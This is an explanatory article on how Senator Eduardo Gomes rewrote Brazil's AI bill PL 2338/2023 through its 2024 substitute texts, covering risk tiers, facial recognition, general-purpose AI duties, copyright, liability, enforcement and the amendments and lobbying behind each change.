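# How Senator Eduardo Gomes rewrote Brazil's AI bill: the successive substitute texts of PL 2338/2023

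## The original bill and the preliminary text of April 2024

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of Brazil's Senate, introduced PL 2338/2023, a bill to regulate artificial intelligence, in May 2023. Senator Eduardo Gomes rewrote it several times during 2024, and on 10 December the Senate passed his version and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. The successive texts differ on which uses of AI the law should ban, what developers of large models must do, when they may use copyrighted works, and who enforces the rules.

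### How a substitute works

When a Senate committee takes up a bill, one senator acts as rapporteur (*relator*), examines the bill and its amendments, and recommends a vote. The rapporteur may also draft a substitute (*substitutivo*), a complete text that replaces the original. Procedurally, a substitute is an amendment. The Senate's docket for the AI bill, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, lists the AI committee's eventual substitute as Amendment 199, and senators filed amendments to it on the day of the floor vote. Once the floor approves a substitute, the new text goes to the Chamber in place of the original. Gomes was the AI bill's rapporteur, so anyone who wanted to add or remove a clause in 2024 had good reason to write to him.

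Gomes represents the state of Tocantins for the Liberal Party (PL), the party of former president Jair Bolsonaro, which is in opposition to President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. He had been the Bolsonaro government's leader in Congress. The Lula government wanted the bill, and Alexandre Padilha, its minister for relations with Congress, called the choice of Gomes as rapporteur an opportunity because it showed that AI did not divide government from opposition. Padilha was speaking at the meeting where Gomes presented his first text, transcribed in Senado Federal's *15ª* (2024). Gomes told the same meeting that the Senate and the federal government had collaborated broadly on the text, and he thanked several ministers by name.

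The committee was the CTIA, the Senate's temporary internal committee on artificial intelligence. Gomes wrote in his June 2024 report that the Senate created it on 15 August 2023 at Pacheco's request. According to a Senate committee record, its members elected Carlos Viana as chair two days later, with Marcos Pontes, an astronaut and Bolsonaro's former science minister, as vice-chair. Viana then appointed Gomes.

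The CTIA examined PL 2338 alongside other AI bills. Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), the minutes of the April meeting, lists ten bills under joint examination, the oldest from 2019. Most came from individual senators, but PL 21/2020 had come from the Chamber, and Gomes described his text as a synthesis of that bill and Pacheco's. He had a practical reason to combine them, since the Chamber would have to approve the result. Three deputies who had worked on PL 21/2020 or followed it closely attended the meeting and spoke in support.

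### The bill of May 2023

In 2022 Pacheco appointed a commission of jurists to draft an AI law. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it. Pacheco's original bill adopted most of the commission's draft and had 45 articles.

Its core was a set of individual rights for people affected by AI systems. They would have the right to know in advance that they were dealing with an AI system, to receive an explanation of its decisions, to contest those decisions and to have a human take part in making them. They would also have rights to privacy and non-discrimination.

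The bill then set up two regulated tiers. The excessive-risk tier banned subliminal techniques that lead people into harm, exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, and social scoring by the state. The high-risk tier covered uses that stayed legal but carried extra duties, such as an algorithmic impact assessment (a documented analysis of the system's effects on fundamental rights). These uses included hiring, credit scoring, health care and criminal investigation.

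Liability depended on a system's risk tier. Suppliers and operators of high-risk or excessive-risk systems would be liable for damage even without fault (strict liability), each to the extent that it contributed to the damage. For other systems, the court would presume fault unless the supplier or operator proved otherwise.

The original bill dealt only briefly with three subjects that were later much debated. It left the executive branch to designate a "competent authority". It barely covered general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many tasks and that other companies can build into their own systems. Suppliers of such systems only had to include possible high-risk uses in the preliminary self-assessment that places a system in a risk tier. The bill's main copyright provision was an exception allowing research and news organisations, museums, archives and libraries to carry out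 text and data mining, the automated extraction of patterns from large bodies of content.

### What Gomes changed in April 2024

Gomes presented his preliminary text on 24 April 2024. It was a provisional draft, published early to attract criticism, and he stressed that it was not a formal report with an analysis and a recommended vote. Viana promised that the committee would evaluate the suggestions one by one. *Inteligência Artificial para a prioridade absoluta dos direitos e do melhor interesse* (2024), a contribution from the children's-rights organisation Instituto Alana, reproduces the draft article by article beside Alana's proposals.

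Gomes kept both risk tiers and expanded the list of bans. Article 13 added systems that help to produce or spread child sexual abuse material, and systems that judge people's traits or past behaviour to predict whether they will commit crimes. The original bill had treated such predictions by the police as high risk but had not banned them. Gomes also banned autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, have unpredictable or indiscriminate effects, or would violate international humanitarian law if used.

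Article 14 prohibited real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, which in practice mostly means facial recognition. It made exceptions for criminal investigations, finding victims and missing people, crimes in progress that carry a maximum sentence above two years, and recapturing fugitives and executing warrants. Only the exception for investigations expressly required a judge's prior authorisation, though a general clause subjected all four to judicial control. The original bill had required both a specific federal statute and a court order for police use, so Article 14 was in some respects looser.

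The original chapter named the high-risk uses, but Article 15 of the draft gave regulators thirteen criteria for identifying them, including the number of people affected, the reversibility of the harm and the danger to elections. Regulators would hold a public consultation before classifying systems as high-risk, and the bill's final provisions let them specify and update the list. A company that thought its system was not high-risk could petition the authorities.

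Gomes also narrowed the law's reach. The draft exempted private non-commercial use, national defence, research and testing that never reaches the market, and open and free standards and formats. He said he had accepted requests from several sectors to reduce the regulatory burden. In his speech he said the research and open-software exemptions covered only systems that are not high risk, but the draft applied that limit only to open standards and formats.

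The largest addition concerned general-purpose AI, on which Gomes wrote a section of three articles. Before release, a developer would have to test for and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and the democratic process, with independent experts taking part. The developer would also have to

- document the risks that remained,
- use only data that it had collected and handled lawfully,
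- limit energy consumption,
- write instructions clear enough for companies further down the chain to meet their own duties, and
- register the model in an official database.

Suppliers of free and open-source models would have the same duties. A supplier that offered its model as an online service would have to keep cooperating with the companies that built on it, unless it gave them the model and the information about its training data, or restricted the service so that they could comply without its help. The section set no size threshold, so small laboratories would have the same duties as large ones, although Article 31 let regulators simplify those duties according to risk. Gomes justified the section mainly by citing disinformation, hatred and violence that weaken democracy, and the effects of these systems on children.

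Gomes called the earlier proposals on copyright "very timid". His draft required suppliers to disclose which protected works they had used in training, following rules the regulator would set. It kept the exception for text and data mining and extended it to educational institutions, but tightened the conditions. Access had to be lawful, the purpose could not be commercial, and institutions controlled by a for-profit company that supplies or operates AI could not use the exception.

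On 8 April, before this draft existed, organisations from music, audiovisual production, publishing, drama and journalism wrote to the senators, together with the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers and the copyright commission of the federal bar association. They recommended provisions to protect the rights of those who create and perform artistic and intellectual works. The timing is consistent with the letter having influenced the draft. But Gomes thanked the Ministry of Culture on this point, rather than the signatories, and he may have settled the clauses before the letter arrived.

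The draft created the SIA, a National System for AI Regulation and Governance, to enforce its rules. The system included a coordinating authority, the existing sector regulators, the competition agency, self-regulatory bodies and accredited certifiers. The coordinating authority would issue binding general rules in collaboration with the other regulators, but it would have full power only over activities with no sector regulator or accredited self-regulatory body. A federal mediation chamber would settle disputes within the system. Fines could reach 50 million reais per infringement, and for companies they could not exceed 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil.

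Gomes argued that nobody could regulate AI in finance better than the Central Bank, or AI in telecommunications better than Anatel, the telecoms agency. "We will not create a monopoly," he said of AI regulation. He thanked associations of banks, fintechs, health insurers, pharmacies, retailers and software companies in this passage, and said they had made him sensitive to the point. This is the clearest case in which Gomes himself connected a feature of the April draft to business lobbying. The draft still left the coordinating authority for the executive to choose. Gomes said he looked favourably on the government's request to give the job to the ANPD, the data protection authority, provided that someone first restructured and strengthened it. (The later texts did name the ANPD.)

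The liability rule stayed as it was.

### The replies of May 2024

The CTIA accepted suggestions until 8 May, two weeks after the meeting. *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), by the Rio de Janeiro technology policy institute ITS Rio, cites the short deadline as its reason for leaving many questions aside, and concentrates on a few points that were simpler to address or had a large impact. The institute also wanted wide participation by citizens and business, so that society could decide what kind of AI regulation suits Brazil. Gomes had already claimed more than 140 public hearings, but those took place before anyone outside had this draft to comment on. Two weeks was a short time to review more than fifty articles.

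The consumer association Idec (2024) sent the most detailed criticism of the liability rule. It wanted strict and joint liability for every AI system, whatever its tier. Idec argued that someone harmed by an opaque system cannot easily find out what went wrong or which company in the chain caused it, and that reversing the burden of proof does not solve this problem. It added that fault-based liability weakens companies' incentive to monitor their products. Idec also called the fault-based rule unconstitutional where the state uses AI, because the Constitution already makes public bodies strictly liable.

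Article 34 weakens part of this objection, since it leaves consumer cases under the Consumer Defence Code, which already imposes strict liability. Idec's demand would therefore matter most outside consumer relations. Joint liability would also let a victim claim the full damages from any company in the chain, whereas the draft held each company liable for its own share.

Idec also objected that Article 15 did not mention credit scoring. It cited research on the credit bureau Serasa Experian, whose scoring used the first three digits of a person's postcode. Those digits had an 83% correlation with where non-white people live.

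Gomes told the committee that he had preserved the rights in Pacheco's bill. Idec replied that he had deleted the original Article 12, on discrimination, and replaced it with a "timid" line in Article 8. Idec is largely right, though it overstates the loss. The draft dropped the operative part of the old article, an express ban on deploying systems that could discriminate. But it still listed a right to non-discrimination and to the correction of bias, and it defined direct and indirect discrimination in Article 4. Alana asked Gomes to restore another deleted provision, the principle that companies must be able to trace decisions throughout a system's life cycle.

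Facial recognition drew the broadest opposition. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024), a coalition of digital-rights groups, wrote to Gomes on 9 May together with criminal-justice organisations, a research group at the federal public defenders' school and the campaign *Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira* ("take my face out of your sights"). According to Idec's summary, the campaign holds that these systems inherently violate people's rights and should not be used in public security. Better accuracy or more court orders would therefore not resolve this objection.

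Instituto Alana backed the coalition and added that the systems misidentify racialised people more often, and that Black teenagers, whom the police already stop unjustly, would bear the consequences. Idec proposed keeping the opening prohibition of Article 14 and striking everything after it, arguing that the exceptions were so wide that they almost became the rule.

Idec and Alana also wanted a complete ban on autonomous weapons. The draft exempted systems for national defence, so Alana argued that its clauses on weapons could only govern use inside Brazil. By permitting weapons under human control, Alana reasoned, those clauses would in effect authorise their use against Brazilians.

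Most of Alana's other requests concerned children. It asked for a ban on profiling them for advertising, for harm to their development to be a criterion for high risk, and for a long new article on their protection. It also wanted general-purpose models not to encourage or teach illegal or dangerous behaviour.

Nearly all of these requests were for more regulation. Idec went furthest, since it also wanted to delete the exemption for open standards. Most requests for less regulation had reached Gomes earlier, and they can be seen in his own account of the exemptions he granted. The businesses he thanked over the SIA are harder to classify, because keeping oversight with existing regulators does not necessarily reduce it. The groups that wanted a stricter law disagreed about intellectual property. The creators' organisations sought firmer rights over their works, while Idec wanted the bill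 to protect intellectual property only in ways that respected its social function.

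## The full substitute of June 2024 and the postponed vote of July

Gomes filed his formal report, with a complete substitute attached, on 7 June 2024. According to the Senado Federal's docket, the committee cancelled the 12 June meeting where it was due to consider the text, and Gomes filed a new report on 18 June and revised it on 4 July. The 7 June text still deserves the closest reading because it was the first to set out the whole scheme with the rapporteur's reasons, and the two later versions mostly adjust it.

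### Risk tiers and the missing credit score

*Parecer da Comissão Temporária sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (Gomes, 2024) kept the two regulated tiers. Article 12 required developers and deployers (companies or public bodies that use a system) to make a preliminary assessment of any system before selling or using it. They had to keep the record for five years even if the risk was low. The authority could reclassify a system after hearing the company's defence, and sector regulators could decide when to simplify or waive the assessment.

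In Article 13, on excessive risk, the June text widened the ban on autonomous weapons to cover every system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The April draft had prohibited only some, such as those without meaningful human control. Idec and Instituto Alana had asked for a complete ban in May, and Gomes thanked them and about thirty other bodies in his report. But the bill still exempted systems developed and used solely for national defence, so it did not resolve Alana's objection that the weapons clauses could only govern use inside Brazil.

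Opponents of facial recognition did worse, because Article 13 kept both April's ban on real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces and its four exceptions. These covered criminal investigations, searches for victims and missing people, crimes in progress, and the capture of fugitives and execution of warrants. Investigators could use the technology only when no other means of proof was available, and police who used it on a crime in progress would have to notify a judge immediately. A public official would have to review every match.

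Gomes went back to a list of high-risk uses, with thirteen named in Article 14. Several concerned access to opportunities and services. These were education, hiring and the management of workers, essential services, and the ranking of emergency calls. Others concerned physical safety in critical infrastructure, autonomous vehicles and medical diagnosis. The rest covered help for judges in establishing facts and applying the law, police analysis of large data sets, administrative authorities' assessment of evidence and prediction of offences, emotion recognition, border control, and content recommendation. The clause on predicting offences is hard to reconcile with Article 13, which banned systems that judge people's traits or past behaviour to estimate whether they will commit an offence.

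Item XIII, on content recommendation, had the largest commercial reach. It covered large-scale, largely automated systems that produce, curate, recommend or distribute content for internet services that aim to maximise the time people spend on them, which in practice means social networks and video platforms. Their feeds would have become high-risk systems, so the companies would have had to appoint a governance officer, log and test the systems, and carry out an algorithmic impact assessment with public conclusions. Gomes argued that these systems can bias political debate and confine people to groups that repeat the same ideas.

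Pacheco's bill had listed credit scoring as high risk. In December 2023 Carlos Viana, the committee's chair, filed Amendment 3 to take it off the list. Gomes rejected this part of the amendment, writing that assessing people's capacity to take on debt undeniably has serious consequences for them and should stay in the high-risk tier. Yet credit scoring does not appear in any of the thirteen high-risk items. The closest is item IV, on access to private and public services considered essential, so credit scoring would be high risk only if credit were judged an essential service. Article 16 also let sector regulators, including the Central Bank for banks, list uses that are not high risk in their own markets.

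Gomes did accept another part of Amendment 3 and removed most biometric identification from the high-risk list. He reasoned that widespread use had shown these systems to be generally harmless, an argument that fits poorly with his ban on their real-time use in public.

### General-purpose AI

Articles 32 to 34 kept most of April's duties for general-purpose AI. (The liability chapter mistakenly reuses the same article numbers.) Developers would still have to test their models with independent experts, record the remaining risks, use lawful data and reduce energy use. The risks to test for included the spread of disinformation and of speech that promotes hatred or violence. Developers would also need a quality-management system and would have to keep their technical documentation available to the authority for ten years. The articles no longer included April's duty to register the model in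 an official database.

The text still had no size threshold and no exemption for open-source developers, and Article 1 excluded general-purpose systems from the lighter regime planned for open standards. Developers would also have had little time to prepare, because these rules would take effect 180 days after publication, while most of the law would take effect after 730 days.

Wagner Meira Júnior, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, questioned the ten-year rule at a hearing on 2 July, transcribed in Senado Federal's *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). He said AI systems can have new versions every day and asked which version the rule would cover. He described the rule as a ten-year guarantee, although the article only required developers to keep documents. His objection still applies to the documents,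 because a developer that updates a model daily would need either thousands of files or a rule on which changes require a new file, and Article 32 did not include one.

### Copyright, with an example

Articles 59 to 64 dealt with copyright. Suppose a company in São Paulo copies a million newspaper stories to train a chatbot, which it will sell by subscription.

The company cannot use the text and data mining exception in Article 60, which covers only non-commercial use in research, journalism, education, museums, archives and libraries. A university could mine the same articles for research if it had lawful access to them, took no more than it needed and did not compete with the newspapers. It would lose the exception if it were affiliated with or controlled by a for-profit AI supplier.

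Article 59 requires the company to disclose which articles it used, in a form that regulation would settle. Article 61 lets each newspaper forbid the use. But the text leaves the procedure to regulation as well, and does not settle whether a newspaper must object before training starts, or what happens to a finished model if it objects afterwards. This matters because the newspaper may only learn of the copying from the disclosure. (Article 61 also refers to the wrong article when it describes the exception.)

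Article 63 provided for payment if a newspaper was willing to license its articles, but the bill set no rate. A sector authority would create a sandbox, an experimental regulatory scheme, in which rightsholders could negotiate individually or collectively, or allow the use for free. The payment calculation would take account of the AI company's economic power, how much it had used, and how far the chatbot's output competed with the originals. A chatbot that summarises the day's news should therefore cost its owner more than one trained on the articles only for grammar. Foreign newspapers could claim payment only if they were domiciled in Brazil or in a country that gives Brazilian authors equivalent protection.

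Article 62 protected newspapers that used these rights. The company's group would commit a competition offence if it also ran a search engine and demoted a newspaper in the results for refusing. Article 64 required AI systems to respect people's rights over their image and voice.

### Liability and governance

Gomes dropped the rule, kept until then from Pacheco's bill, that made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable. Consumer cases would stay under the Consumer Defence Code and all others under the Civil Code, which imposes strict liability for activities that are dangerous by nature. A judge would consider the system's risk tier in deciding whether the Civil Code's strict liability applied, and could reverse the burden of proof if the victim could not reasonably establish what had gone wrong. Gomes argued that much AI is already part of everyday life and that the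 existing codes had proved adequate. Idec had asked for strict liability in every tier, so outside consumer law it was further from its goal than it had been in April.

The SIA now had three parts: a coordinating authority that the executive would name, the sector regulators, and a council for regulatory cooperation called CRIA. The coordinator would still issue binding general rules but would have full powers only where no sector regulator existed. Sector regulators would make the final decisions on technical questions in their own markets and could relax many of the law's duties there.

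Fines were still capped at 50 million reais and 2% of revenue, but the provision is so badly drafted that it is unclear which cap applies to a company when the two differ. The authority could also suspend a system, and a company that supplied a prohibited system would face at least a fine and a partial or total suspension of its activities.

### The revisions of 18 June and 4 July

By 18 June Gomes had ruled on 55 amendments, but the result was still provisional. The transcript of that day's meeting, Senado Federal's *16ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), records him apologising for formal errors and saying that the previous 48 hours of bargaining had left him reading out a text he did not entirely agree with.

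The new version named the ANPD as coordinator, as the government had wanted. Gomes accepted several amendments from Alessandro Vieira, a senator who mostly sought a stricter law. One extended the bans to the development of prohibited systems, and another made public participation in impact assessments the default. Other changes favored business. Gomes exempted companies that only distribute AI systems from impact assessments and revised almost all the high-risk uses so that they would not cover whole sectors. He limited some copyright responsibilities to developers and partly accepted an amendment meant to keep strict liability from becoming the general rule. He rejected Senator Izalci Lucas's proposals to delete Article 14 and to confine the entire law to high-risk systems.

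The second report contradicted itself on credit scoring. Gomes repeated that it should remain high risk, then rejected an amendment from Vieira on including it. In the revised report of 4 July, which he read out in Senado Federal's *20ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he treated the partial acceptance of Amendment 3 as having excluded credit scoring from the high-risk category. He described the change as an adjustment to wording that had failed to reflect this, although his reports of 7 and 18 June had argued the opposite. The amendment's author is on record, but Gomes gave no reason for the reversal. The banks' federation, Febraban, had spoken at a hearing the day before the revised report, which is suggestive but does not show that it influenced the change.

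The other main changes of 4 July were these:

- Recommendation systems would be high risk only where they could pose relevant risks to the law's foundations.
- Developers of general-purpose AI would keep their documentation for five years instead of ten.
- The chapter on oversight would take effect on publication, but its sanctions would come later, to give companies time to adapt.
- The copyright rules would apply immediately.
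- Public and private bodies could mine data to detect copyright infringement.

Most of this helped business, as did a new reference to trade secrets among the law's foundations, which Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira had proposed. The exception was copyright, where Gomes rejected all eight pending amendments, defending the rights of the creative industry. Meira's criticism may have prompted the cut from ten years to five, which came two days later, but Gomes did not explain the change. He also rejected the two pending amendments on the duties of general-purpose AI developers.

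### Who wrote the amendments

When Gomes filed his first report, senators had proposed six amendments to PL 2338. By 11 July there were 145. Laércio Oliveira filed 26 of them, including 20 on 18 June. Vieira came next with 18, and Vanderlan Cardoso, Marcos Pontes, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas filed 15 each.

The Senado Federal's docket lists the senator who signed each amendment, but that senator may not have drafted it. Describing his own practice on 18 June, Oliveira said that someone who knows the subject better brings an idea "and we turn it into an amendment". He had received many visitors about AI in the previous ten days but named none of them. Marcos Rogério likewise said that various sectors had brought demands to his office.

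Three of Oliveira's first four amendments have a counterpart from Mecias de Jesus. Both senators wanted to delete the definition of generative AI, make developers primarily responsible for impact assessments, and stop authorities from adding the new penalties to those under data protection and consumer law. A shared outside source would explain this overlap well, but the overlap doesn't prove there was one, because Gomes grouped the amendments by their aim and two texts with the same aim can have different authors. Vieira and Rogério Carvalho, who were on the other side of the argument, also filed matching proposals on the burden of proof.

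Viana and Gomes alleged a campaign to delay the bill. Viana complained on 18 June that participants in the hearings had already submitted 40 amendments and that the same sector was now producing 40 or 50 more. Gomes found it strange that the people asking for more time had attended all the earlier hearings. He demanded that companies and associations put their names to their proposals, and that those who wanted no regulation admit it. Neither senator identified a company, so the allegation is based on their statements and the pattern of filings.

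### The case for delay and the charge of censorship

Marcos Pontes, the committee's vice-chair, gave the best argument for more time. He pointed out that the 2023 hearings, most of which he had chaired, had dealt with Pacheco's bill, and that the new text differed substantially from it. He also warned that technology companies can easily move abroad, taking jobs and tax revenue with them. Fabiano Contarato, a senator from Lula's Workers' Party, replied that the committee had already held ten hearings with more than 80 guests, and that the floor and the Chamber would debate the bill again. Pontes had the stronger case, because the earlier hearings had not examined the new text. The committee approved his request and held three more hearings, from 1 to 3 July.

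Business representatives dominated the first session, which covered risk categories. The speakers included the technology director of the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) and representatives of software companies, the Brazilian AI association and Conselho Digital, an association of internet companies. A government relations manager at Google Brazil spoke on 3 July, as did the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat.

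On 4 July, Gomes singled out CNI when discussing industrial development. He conceded that Brazil lacked a policy to foster its own technology and was turning its factories into assemblers of foreign parts. He then criticised parties that negotiate a point, get what they want and reopen the negotiation, which he called stalling or even a boycott. He did not say whether he meant CNI.

Some critics also claimed that the compulsory preliminary assessment amounted to prior censorship. Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, which supported the 18 June text with some criticisms, replied at the 2 July hearing that the assessment only determines a system's risk tier and does not prevent anyone from developing or using it. She also cited a European Commission study estimating that only 5% to 15% of systems would be high risk under the EU's AI Act, with extra costs of 5% to 10% for those not already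 regulated. Those figures are only a rough guide for Brazil, whose list of high-risk uses was different.

Guedes was right about the preliminary assessment, but the critics had a stronger case on disinformation. Article 38 of the 7 June text required companies to report serious violations of information integrity and the spread of disinformation as incidents, and let the authority order measures to reverse or reduce their effects. To use that power, the authority would have to judge which information was reliable. Viana's assurance on 18 June that the report stayed far away from fake news was therefore too strong, at least for the 7 June version.

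Gomes had already softened the language. His first report referred to banning systems meant to spread false news or promote hatred, while his second referred to systems meant to violate information integrity. He credited that concept to the OECD and UNESCO and presented it as a protection for free expression. On 4 July he insisted that the committee was not voting on the separate bill against fake news or on the electoral code. Esperidião Amin, a senator from outside the committee who had come to raise concerns about matters that belong in other laws, said this reassured him but that he would wait to see the final text. The new test for recommendation systems may not have eased such concerns, since it depended on risks to the law's foundations, which in the 7 June text included information integrity and the fight against disinformation.

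### The postponement of 9 July

Viana set the committee vote for the morning of 9 July. Pacheco wanted the full Senate to vote the following week, before the winter recess. Jaques Wagner, the government's leader in the Senate, had also asked for a committee vote before the recess. The committee's mandate was due to expire in August.

Seven more amendments arrived on 8 July and five on the day of the meeting. Marcos Rogério, a member of Gomes's party, also filed two requests, one to postpone the discussion and the other to postpone the vote. The committee postponed the bill that day, but the Senate's docket gives no reason and records no vote on either request, so it is unclear whether Rogério's requests caused the delay. Viana declared both requests moot in November. Gomes had said on 4 July that he would keep negotiating if his changes proved insufficient, and the new amendments gave him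 more to negotiate. On 11 July the bill went back to him, with four further amendments from Mecias de Jesus.

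## The revisions of November and December 2024 and the committee vote

After the July postponement, Gomes took more than four months to produce another text. The committee held one more public hearing in that time, on 4 September, about self-regulation and good practice. Senado Federal's *Resultado da 22ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) records that Marcos Pontes had requested it. Two of the five speakers represented organisations in Washington: Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of technology companies, and Matthew Reisman of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank on data policy. The others were Ronaldo Lemos of ITS Rio, a lawyer from the industry confederation CNI, and the lawyer Luis Fernando Prado. No consumer, labour or artists' organisation spoke.

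The next text proposed much lighter regulation, but several of its changes began before the hearing. The Senado Federal's docket shows that in November Gomes fully accepted five amendments he had rejected on 4 July. They came from Pontes, Marcos Rogério, Laércio Oliveira and Izalci Lucas, who generally wanted less regulation. The hearing may have helped change his mind, but he did not say so.

### The text of 28 November

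Gomes read out the new version on 28 November. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), he presented it as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulating a technology too early may stifle it and regulating it too late may allow irreparable harm. In his written report of the same date, the *Complementação de Voto*, he put more weight on the danger of regulating too early. He called the text "even more pro-innovation" and said that it regulated much less in advance and more after the fact. He contrasted the bill with the European approach, citing Mario Draghi's 2024 criticism of the EU's regulatory burden.

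The most important change was to Article 12. The June text required every developer and deployer to make a preliminary assessment before selling or using a system. The November text encouraged the assessment as good practice but did not require it. The high-risk duties would still apply to a listed system whether or not anyone had assessed it. But a company that skipped the assessment would have no record of why it thought its system was low risk, and the authority would have to find the system on its own.

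Gomes's explanation for this is hard to follow. Mecias de Jesus had proposed deleting the assessment in Amendment 135, and Gomes rejected the idea because the procedure was important for sorting systems by risk. One page later he made it optional and credited Amendment 146, which Senator Mara Gabrilli had filed on 4 November. By his own summary, Gabrilli had not asked for that. Her amendment was mostly about health care, and on Article 12 it sought only a quicker way to accept analyses by foreign authorities. It also proposed

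- letting hospitals use remote biometrics to monitor patients,
- having companies with a sector regulator report each serious incident only once, and
- letting the health regulator decide how widely to publish impact assessments.

Gomes gave sector regulators a larger role in incident reports and in registering high-risk systems, as she wanted. But none of the requests he described was the source of the voluntary assessment. He gave his clearest reason for it on 3 December, when he said he had relaxed the rules on assessments to respect and encourage economic freedom.

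In *Classificação de Riscos* (2025), Coalizão Direitos na Rede later argued for making the assessment compulsory again. It reasoned that the duty would not affect innovation at all, since the bill exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. That goes too far, because companies pay for research in the hope of selling the result. Still, the duty is only a simplified self-assessment, and the coalition accepted that smaller firms could have lighter requirements.

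The November text widened the research exemption to cover all research, testing and development before launch, except testing in real conditions. It also exempted individuals' non-commercial use of any system, including general-purpose AI. Gomes linked both changes to amendments from Rogério and Oliveira. Existing laws on consumers, data protection, the environment and copyright would still apply to research, and Gomes made this clearer in December at Senator Efraim Filho's request.

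Gomes also removed the governance officer, accepting four amendments from Pontes, Rogério and Oliveira because he did not want to make companies' internal structures rigid. He restricted the right to human involvement in decisions so that it covered only high-risk systems. AI in education would be high risk only when it was a determining factor in selecting students or when it assessed their progress. Public participation in impact assessments, which Alessandro Vieira had strengthened in June, would now come only after the assessments.

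In one November change, Gomes made the bill stricter, at least briefly, by banning any system that makes it possible to produce child sexual abuse material, whatever its developer intended. Read literally, the ban could have covered an ordinary image generator that someone misused. By 3 December, he was describing a far narrower ban on systems whose purpose was to produce such material.

Gomes confirmed the data protection authority (ANPD) as coordinator of the governance system (SIA) and repeated that the authority needed restructuring. The sector regulators would not be subordinate to it. Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus later tried to remove the ANPD's direct power over activities with no sector regulator, but Gomes kept that power and only clarified it. He also refused Oliveira's request for three seats in the SIA for business confederations, because the system was meant to coordinate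 public bodies, not to represent sectors.

Critics blamed the government as well as business for the weaker text. Brasil de Fato published a complaint that the government was helping to dismantle the proposal while Lula called for AI governance at the G20. The government seems to have been divided. 1619 Education lists the development ministry and CNI among those whose proposals Gomes rejected.

### Amendment 104 and the large-scale criterion

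Under the June text, regulators deciding whether other uses were high risk had to consider whether an organisation was implementing the system on a large scale. In Amendment 104, Izalci Lucas proposed removing this criterion. Gomes left the amendment off his list of accepted proposals on 4 July, then "reconsidered" it in November and deleted the criterion from Article 15.

His reason was that most AI systems learn from large volumes of data, so the criterion could impose a heavy regulatory burden. But the criterion concerned how widely a system was implemented, and a model trained on an enormous dataset may serve a single hospital. Gomes seemed unsure whether he had removed the criterion. In his speech on 28 November, he said that classification would not depend only on scale of use, which implied that scale was still one of the criteria.

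In Amendment 146, Gabrilli had proposed a compromise in which scale would count only when it came with a risk of harm. This would have met the objection about regulatory burden while still letting regulators pay more attention to harmful systems that reach millions of people. Gomes did not explain why he deleted the criterion instead.

It is unclear whether anyone outside the Senate was behind the amendment. Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump* describes a March 2024 trip to Washington on which Brazilian senators met executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It reports that two of the senators then filed dozens of amendments, some in identical language. Chico Rodrigues, a member of the committee, later named five senators on what was probably the same trip: himself, Pontes, Sergio Moro, Esperidião Amin and Jorge Seif. He did not name Lucas.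 Lucas told the committee that he had focused on preventing restrictions on innovation and that Gomes had accepted ten of his amendments.

### How the platform clauses disappeared

The 28 November text still classified content recommendation as high risk. Viana allowed further amendments until 2 December, and by the next day senators had filed 49 more, 19 of them from Mecias de Jesus. He, Rogério and Lucas each proposed taking internet applications off the high-risk list. Gomes agreed and removed content recommendation from the list in his *Complementação de Voto* of 3 December, two days before the committee voted.

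Rogério's Amendment 153 would also stop regulators from adding new high-risk uses because of the danger those uses posed to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process or political pluralism. It would delete Article 31, on the foreseeable risks of generative AI, as well. Under his Amendment 157, only a separate law could regulate online content where free expression was at stake, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend that content. Gomes rejected these proposals on 3 December, noting that the UN, UNESCO and the G20 had discussed and adopted the concept of information integrity, but accepted them on 5 December.

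| Provision | 28 November | 3 December | 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content recommendation on the high-risk list | Yes | No | No |
| Danger to information integrity, free expression and democracy as a criterion for new high-risk uses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Article 31, on the risks of generative AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only a separate law may regulate online content that affects free expression | No | No | Yes |
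| Companies must report serious violations of information integrity | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Removing recommendation systems from the list would not alone have stopped regulators from adding them later. The changes of 5 December removed the most obvious ground for doing so, and the new Article 77, from Amendment 157, appears to rule it out altogether.

The duty to report violations remained because Gomes rejected another of Rogério's amendments, saying the clause was about reporting serious incidents. Senators disagreed about whether information integrity was still one of the law's general principles. Rogério said it had been removed, while Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, praised Gomes for including it. Rodrigues was probably right, because the principle was in Article 2 on 3 December and Gomes did not mention that article when he read out his deletions.

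### Free expression against oversight

Gomes said the clause on internet applications was too generic and could have undesirable effects on important sectors. This is a fairer criticism of his July revision, which depended on undefined "relevant risks", than of his June wording. The June wording specified the kind of platform it covered, so the criticism doesn't fit it well, and Gomes could have gone back to it.

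Rogério's objection was broader. He asked who would have the power to decide which information was reliable, and warned of a "ministry of truth". The justification in his *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023* relies on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires any restriction on free expression to have an express basis in law. This is a good argument against letting regulators add high-risk uses based on a concept as vague as information integrity, but a weaker one against the high-risk list itself, which Congress would have voted on as part of a law. High-risk status also would not have specified which posts a platform should remove.

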